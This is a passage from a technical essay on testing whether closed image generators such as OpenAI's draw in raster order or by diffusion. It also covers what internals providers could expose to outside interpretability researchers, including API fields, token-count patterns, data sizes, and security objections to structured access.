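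Such a trend could also come from prompt order, because the bottom string usually comes last in the prompt. Text encoders may handle the end of a long prompt less well, and CLIP cuts prompts off after 77 tokens. Generating half the pictures from prompts that list the strings from bottom to top would separate the two explanations. In those pictures, errors caused by prompt order would move to the top rows, while errors caused by position in the image would stay at the bottom. Even if the errors stay at the bottom, a diffusion model could have learned the trend from its training data, for example if most of the documents had clear headings and small print below.

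Prompt word order is worth testing separately. A researcher would compare "a red cube and a blue ball" with "a blue ball and a red cube", and independently vary which object is on the left. With CLIP, as *TIE* (2026) also stresses, the later object can take on the earlier one's colour but not the reverse, so a diffusion model that relies on CLIP should show more leakage onto the second object. An autoregressive backbone that processes its prompt from left to right has the same restriction and could show this pattern too. A diffusion model with T5 alone might not, since T5 processes text in both directions. The result would therefore be evidence of how the system processes text, but would reveal little about how it generates the image. A chat model that reorders the objects before the image is generated would weaken or reverse any effect.

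### Errors that grow with the number of objects

More objects mean more opportunities for error, so a falling success rate is no evidence of any particular mechanism. The proper baseline assumes that errors are independent. If a generator gets each element right with probability p, it should get all n elements right with probability

P(all correct) = pⁿ

People judged 84.4% of the individual elements in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's GenEval 2 pictures to be correct. If errors were independent, a prompt with n elements would produce an entirely correct picture with probability 0.844ⁿ. Averaged over prompts with three to ten elements, this gives 36%, compared with the 31% observed. Much of the drop in entirely correct pictures on complex prompts therefore comes from having more elements to get wrong.

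Only a departure from this baseline would be informative. If objects compete for attention, as Chefer and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion, success should fall faster than pⁿ, especially for similar objects. A raster-order generator can attend to the objects it has already drawn, which could help it draw the right number, but a crowded picture might leave no space for the last few. These predictions overlap too much to tell the designs apart. In the comparison by Shahabadi and colleagues, the best diffusion model scored 0.613 on counting and the best next-scale model scored 0.612. Training on pictures with many labelled objects could also improve counting in either design.

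### Whether a late element can change an early one

The most promising test extends OpenAI's scratchpad evaluations of Images 2.5 by reversing the order of the working and the answer. The prompt contains a long calculation and asks for both, with the working above the answer in one version and below it in the other. A raster-order generator should do better in the first version, because only there can it use the finished working to produce the answer. The layout should matter less for a diffusion model.

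The main rival explanation is that models do better with layouts that are common in their training data. Most documents there put the working before the answer, so a diffusion model may also do better with that order. Placing the working and the answer side by side provides a control. Readers of English expect the working on the left, but a raster-order generator fills both columns row by row, so neither column is complete before the other. Order would therefore matter in both vertical and side-by-side layouts if familiarity explains the difference, but mainly in vertical layouts if raster order does.

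The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of correct answers in 200 pictures per layout, for two open models and one closed system.

| Layout | Open raster-order model | Open diffusion model | Closed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working above answer | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Answer above working | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| Working left of answer | 41% | 33% | 40% |
| Answer left of working | 37% | 30% | 38% |

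The closed system loses 21 points when the answer moves to the top, more than four times the standard error, but only 2 points when it moves to the left. This would be good evidence of raster-order generation. It would not show what kind of decoder the system uses, because a hybrid with a raster-order backbone would behave the same way even if a diffusion decoder rendered the pixels.

The test can reveal raster order, but a negative result would not rule it out. If the closed system gave the right answer in nearly every layout, a language model had probably solved the problem before the drawing began. If it did equally badly in all four layouts, the generator might be a diffusion model, a next-scale generator or a raster-order model that can't use the working it has drawn.

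Researchers should first check that these tests work on open models. Emu3.5 is particularly suitable because it was later converted to parallel prediction. If the gap between the first two layouts is large in the original and shrinks after the conversion, the test responds to the order of generation. If the gap stays the same, the conversion may have preserved a pattern learned in sequential training, and a similar gap in a closed system would not show that it still generates images from top to bottom.

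## What a provider would need to expose

Tests on finished pictures may show the order in which a closed system draws, but they cannot examine its attention, directions or features. A provider could let outsiders study these without publishing its weights by offering structured access, or controlled use of parts of a model's internals. How much the provider would have to add depends on what its interface already returns.

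### What OpenAI's image API returns

Developers use OpenAI's image generators through an API, and *Create image*, the reference page for its main call, lists every field in the request and the response. A request contains a prompt of up to 32,000 characters and optional settings such as size, quality and complexity. The response contains the finished picture and the number of tokens used. Neither includes a random seed, the identities of the image tokens or their log-probabilities.

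On request, the API also sends up to three partial images during generation. OpenAI's *Images* lists a sequence number and a timestamp for each, but not the number of tokens or denoising steps completed at that point.

Developers can see a rewritten prompt only if they go through a chat model that calls the image generator as a tool. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that the chat model revises the prompt automatically and returns the new version. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for "a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't settle who wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter, so the chat model has bound the attribute before the image generator runs. A direct call to the image generator returns no revised prompt, but it may still rewrite the prompt internally. A note on vector graphics in the reference mentions an option named "prompt_rewriter"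 that the list of parameters omits.

| Output or setting | What outsiders can test with it |
|---|---|
| Final picture | Error rates, positions of errors, traces of the decoder |
| Partial images | Whether the picture seems to grow from the top or sharpen everywhere |
| Revised prompt | Which choices the chat model made before the drawing |
| Token counts | How the count depends on the picture's size and shape |
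| Complexity | Which errors disappear with more planning |
| Quality | Which errors disappear with more rendering effort |
| Stage of a refusal | Whether a filter blocked the request or the picture |

According to OpenAI's developer guide, Images 2.6 uses high complexity by default, so a test that doesn't change the setting measures planning as well as drawing. The API response lists text tokens and image tokens separately. If the text count rises with complexity, the model probably plans in words. A count that stays at zero wouldn't rule this out, because OpenAI may not report the planning.

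The missing seed makes every comparison more expensive. With a seed, a researcher can change one word of the prompt and keep the random draws the same, so that much of the chance variation cancels. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two pictures from the same seed, then

pictures needed with shared seeds = (1 − ρ) · pictures needed without

At ρ = 0.8, a fifth as many images would be enough. The reduction would probably be smaller in an autoregressive generator, where changing one token alters the context for all later tokens.

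Outsiders also lost access to gpt-image-1, the only generator in OpenAI's API that the company's "autoregressive" label clearly covered, when OpenAI shut it down on 23 October 2026. According to the guide, all GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 have been shut down, although the reference still lists gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini as supported. The versions of Images 2.0 and 2.5 have dated snapshots, which keep a model fixed while a study runs, but the reference lists none for 2.6.

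### A row pattern in the old token counts

The guide still gives one useful detail about the closed models, the number of image tokens they used at each size and quality, and all nine numbers follow the same rule.

| Quality | Square, 1024 × 1024 | Portrait, 1024 × 1536 | Landscape, 1536 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 272 = 16 × 17 | 408 = 24 × 17 | 400 = 16 × 25 |
| Medium | 1,056 = 32 × 33 | 1,584 = 48 × 33 | 1,568 = 32 × 49 |
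| High | 4,160 = 64 × 65 | 6,240 = 96 × 65 | 6,208 = 64 × 97 |

If a token covers a square 64, 32 or 16 pixels wide at low, medium and high quality, then each count equals

rows × (columns + 1)

The extra token in each row looks like an end-of-line marker. A portrait picture and a landscape picture of the same area have the same number of patches, but the portrait used more tokens because it has more rows.

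A model that writes its tokens row by row has an obvious use for such a marker, and OpenAI had already called this technology autoregressive. Together, these two facts make a raster-order backbone likely for gpt-image-1. They don't prove it, because a diffusion transformer could also use a marker to represent the picture's shape, and a billing formula doesn't have to match the network. The same table covers GPT Image 1.5, which is some evidence that it kept the layout.

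At the low setting, each token accounts for 64 by 64 pixels, sixteen times the area of a LlamaGen token. Either the decoder adds a lot of detail that the tokens don't specify, as a diffusion decoder can, or the system generates a small image and enlarges it.

The rule fails for the current models. The guide's price calculator shows 824 tokens for a picture from Images 2.6. The most nearly square grid of 824 tokens is 8 by 103, which is far outside OpenAI's 3:1 limit on the sides. According to the guide, a larger picture from gpt-image-2 sometimes uses fewer tokens than a smaller one. Anyone willing to pay for the pictures could chart the token counts over hundreds of sizes and look for a new rule.

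### The least that each comparison requires

The table lists what a provider would need to expose for four kinds of comparison with open diffusion models. "On the server" means the provider's computers must use the data but need not send it to the researcher.

| Exposed item | Attribution maps | Semantic directions | Sparse features | Erasure tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture class, stage boundaries, final prompt | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
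| Image tokens and a way to decode them | Needed | Useful | On the server | On the server |
| Logits with and without the prompt | Useful | Useful | Useful | On the server |
| Attention from image to text positions | Needed | No | No | Useful |
| Activations at chosen layers | Useful | On the server | On the server | Useful |
| Denoising states | For a diffusion decoder | For a diffusion decoder | For a diffusion decoder | For a diffusion decoder |
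| Changing activations and rerunning | To test cause | Needed | To test cause | Useful |
| Fine-tuning with a chosen loss | No | No | No | On the server |

A provider can supply the first row in a few sentences, and the other rows are hard to interpret without it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a writer who attributed a language model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned that the model had received no such training. Classifying HunyuanImage 3.0 as a next-scale model is the same sort of mistake.

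If OpenAI still runs GPT-4o's image generator internally, a decoding service would settle much of the argument about the generator's design. A researcher could send the same sequence of image tokens to the decoder twenty times and compare the pictures to see which details the tokens fix and which vary with the decoder's random noise. Twenty identical pictures would point to a single-pass decoder or a diffusion decoder with fixed noise. If the decoder also reads the prompt, the service would show whether the prompt can override the tokens. Researchers would need the denoising states only to find out when a detail appears during decoding.

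For **attribution maps**, the minimum is one number for each pair of image position and prompt token, averaged over heads and layers. Averaging may hide the most informative heads. If 10 of a model's 1,280 heads link colours to objects and the rest attend to sinks, those 10 make up 0.8% of the average. A provider could avoid this and still keep the data small by letting researchers choose the heads, or by multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector before averaging.

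To test whether a map shows a cause, a researcher has to change something and run the model again. With an autoregressive generator, the researcher can do this in two ways. The first is to generate a new picture from the altered state, which shows the effect a user would see but mixes it with sampling noise. The second is to hold the finished image tokens fixed and measure how the change alters the logits at each position, which takes one pass and needs no seed. For example, if blocking attention to "red" lowers the logits of red-looking tokens only along the rim of a cup, the tokens below the rim probably took their colour from their neighbours.

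**Semantic directions** require relatively little disclosure. The researcher sends pairs of contrasting prompts, names a layer by its relative depth and chooses a strength. The provider's server builds the steering vector, applies it and returns the pictures, so the researcher never sees the vector. Bucknall and Trager make the more general point that a provider can let researchers modify a model's internals without letting them inspect those internals.

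For **sparse features**, the provider trains the dictionary and lets researchers submit a shared set of pictures. Its server converts the pictures to image tokens, runs them through the model, and returns each feature's highest activation on each picture. These activations are enough to look for matches with features of SDXL or FLUX.1. The provider should also train a second dictionary on the same model, so that researchers know how well its features match between dictionaries, and let researchers switch on a feature by number.

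**Erasure** is the only comparison that requires changing the weights. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not offer a loss like OBLIVIATE's, which compares prompted and unprompted logits. A provider could instead run a published erasure method itself and return images generated before and after, passing the prompts to the generator unaltered.

### How much data this involves

Take a hypothetical model with 4,096 image tokens, 100 text tokens, 32 heads in each of 40 layers, and 2 bytes per value. The attention from image to text positions then takes up

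4,096 × 100 × 32 × 40 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

for a single picture. Averaging over heads and layers divides this by 1,280. For the other rows, assume that activations are 8,192 numbers wide and that the codebook has 131,072 entries, as in Emu3.5.

| Data for one picture | Size |
|---|---|
| Identities of the image tokens | 16 KB |
| Attention to text, averaged over heads and layers | 0.8 MB |
| Attention to text, averaged over heads only | 33 MB |
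| Attention to text, every head and layer | 1.05 GB |
| Attention among image tokens, every head and layer | 21 GB |
| Activations of one layer | 67 MB |
| Activations of all layers | 2.7 GB |
| Twenty highest logits per token, with and without the prompt | 0.7 MB |
| All logits, with and without the prompt | 2.1 GB |

The token identities, averaged attention and short list of logits total about 1.5 MB, compared with 3.1 MB for an uncompressed 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, so bandwidth is no reason to withhold them. Producing them would take some engineering, because fast implementations discard the attention weights as they go and the server would have to compute them separately.

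Tracing a colour from token to token should run on the server, because explaining even one cup locally would require downloading 21 GB of data (see the row for attention among image tokens).

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than drawing a map. One layer's activations for a million pictures come to 67 TB. A researcher could manage with somewhat less by sampling tokens, because neighbouring ones resemble one another. The 384 million vectors that Surkov and colleagues used per block would occupy 6.3 TB at this width. Even transferring the full 67 TB would be inconvenient but feasible, taking 13 days at 60 MB per second.

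It is still better for the provider to train the dictionary. The provider could then keep both the raw activations and the finished dictionary, which takes about 2 GB for 64,000 features. For matching, researchers would need only each feature's highest activation on each of 10,000 test pictures, which comes to 1.3 GB.

### Running experiments on someone else's server

Software for this exists. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for studying models too large for most laboratories. A researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes values inside a network. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, receives the graph, runs the model with those operations inserted and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.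 In one example, three lines of code strengthen three neurons in a language model, which then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

An older service, Petals, sends a layer's activations to the researcher's machine, which changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster for such interventions because it doesn't send the activations over the network. The same design would let a provider compute an attribution map where the model runs and return 0.8 MB instead of a gigabyte. NNsight also works with any network built in PyTorch, a common programming library, so it is not limited to language models.

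NDIF hosts no closed models, but its developers write that companies could support it while keeping their parameters secret. At least one closed developer, Anthropic, has built a comparable tool for its own staff, Garçon, which lets them inspect models remotely. To submit a request to NDIF, a researcher first downloads a version of the model without its weights, which would reveal the architecture that OpenAI has declined to describe. A version for closed models could instead offer a few named access points, such as "backbone, halfway". The company would also need a rule about which values researchers may save.

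*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this kind of arrangement "de facto white-box" access, meaning that auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. It also describes a variant in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and the provider runs the finished code on the real one. Open image generators such as Emu3.5 and GLM-Image would make good mock models because anyone can check the code's results against their weights. Code that gives the right answer on them deserves more trust when the provider runs it on a closed system.

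Researchers would still depend on the provider's honesty, but they could check some of what it returns. The tokens should decode to the picture the API delivered. The reported logits should match how often the model picks each token. For example, if they give a token a 73% chance at each of 1,000 positions, the model should have picked that token at about 730 of them, allowing for any temperature or cut-off the provider discloses. Neither check covers attention or activations. To check those, researchers would need to rerun the model with a changed value and see whether the picture changes in the way the reported numbers suggest.

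### Research access since 2023

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five categories: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information about the model. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Of these, 14 studied models that their authors' own organisation had built, 9 studied open models, and 2 combined several kinds of access.

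Even so, the "research API" they recommend doesn't include access to internals. It would offer logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and information about the model. For image generators, that would be enough to answer the design question and run part of the erasure tests, but not to obtain attribution maps, directions or features. They say they left internals out because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them are immature. The second reason is weaker than it was in 2023, because several groups have since steered image generators through their activations and checked the results against controls.

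Casper and colleagues go further and argue that rigorous audits need access to internals. They object that black-box testing prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. With a closed image generator, this means auditors can't distinguish a filter from the model behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) more cautiously treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it works for any architecture and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because auditors can count a generator's errors from its images alone but need deeper access to find the cause.

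Other proposals concern who should decide what access researchers get. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that companies provide stable, clearly labelled versions and a structured access programme, and that policy makers create a programme with an independent mediator. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it is still unclear how each form of access changes the risk of theft and misuse. A mediator would therefore have little evidence to use when a company and a researcher disagree about a request.

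Most access schemes from 2025 and 2026 serve purposes other than interpretability research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it and time for the work. This is in line with the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give evaluators adequate resources. An evaluator could appeal to that requirement to test for dangerous capabilities, but probably not to compare attention maps.

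A paper by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, covers secure access to closed models for evaluation companies and independent researchers. According to a summary by Smart Thinking (2026), the paper recommends a shared vocabulary for tiers of access and warns against letting security concerns block safety-critical evaluation. A later RUSI commentary, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. Academics who study how image generators work don't fit easily into any of these groups.

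Some AI companies voluntarily run access programmes for university researchers. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Bucknall and Trager described OpenAI's programme in 2023 as subsidised use of its models. A subsidy lets researchers generate more images, which helps them study rare errors, but it doesn't give them any new kind of output. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that the gap between what laboratory staff and outsiders can do with a model may widen. The gap was already wide for image generators in 2022, when only Google's researchers could edit Imagen's attention.

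### Imitation, design secrets and unfiltered pictures

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to expose a model's internals, the most serious being that internals can help a competitor copy the model. Competitors can already imitate a model to some extent using only its finished images, as the training of BLIP3-o on GPT-4o's images showed. Logits would help them more because they include the model's scores for the alternatives to each chosen token.

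Activations can give away the weights themselves. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the weights without much difficulty, and a small calculation shows why. A linear layer multiplies each input vector x by a fixed matrix W:

y = W · x

In the hypothetical model, x has 8,192 entries, so 8,192 independent pairs of x and y determine W. Two pictures supply that many pairs. In practice, an attacker would need more pictures because of rounding errors and because activations tend to concentrate in a few directions, but a patient attacker could collect thousands.

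The calculation needs the values on both sides of the same matrix, so a provider that releases activations at a single point gives away much less. Similarly, Casper and colleagues consider a small subset of the weights unlikely to be dangerous, but say that the products of weights and incoming activations may allow reconstruction. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and having a third party decide. Releasing full logits can also expose the width of the final layer. If that layer is 8,192 numbers wide, all the logit vectors lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and three pictures would be enough to measure it. Releasing only the twenty highest values hides the width from this simple attack.

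Most of the comparisons can avoid the problem, because the researcher needs pictures, counts and correlations rather than raw activations. Attribution maps are the exception, because an averaged attention map has to leave the server. But that map contains only one number for every 1,280 the model computed, so reconstructing weights from it would be much harder.

The second objection is that access would reveal the model's design. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed doubted that a company could open its internals without revealing the number and size of a model's components. Reporting only relative depths and averaged maps would hide most of this. The provider would have to disclose the architecture class, since every comparison depends on it, but that reveals little. OpenAI published it for GPT-4o in 2025, and competitors still had to work out everything that makes such a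 model good. A confidentiality agreement would be a poor substitute for publication. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that it could keep researchers from publishing results that rely on the protected information, which would leave the question unanswered for the public.

Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the company's premises for inspections that need more access than an interface can safely offer. They point to nuclear inspectors, who work on site, and to financial auditors, who face penalties under their contracts and professional rules if they leak information. They add that staff who move to a competitor may be a greater risk than auditors. The cost of such visits would be hard to justify for a question about colour binding, but easier to justify for checking a claim that a model can no longer produce a dangerous kind of image.

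The objection most specific to image generators is that intermediate data could reveal unfiltered pictures. Filtering the finished picture does not help if the researcher has already received the tokens and can decode them. A provider can withhold all intermediate data until the finished picture has passed the filter, and also filter everything the decoding service produces. OpenAI already faces a version of this problem because it streams partial images before the final one is ready.

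Researchers can test whether an erasure method transfers to a closed generator using harmless images. They have already measured erasure with churches, Van Gogh's style and the Coca-Cola logo. If negative guidance removes churches from a closed generator's images and leaves other buildings intact, the method has transferred. For nudity or gore, the provider could run the same test internally and release only the detector's counts, its error rate and the scores for ordinary captions.
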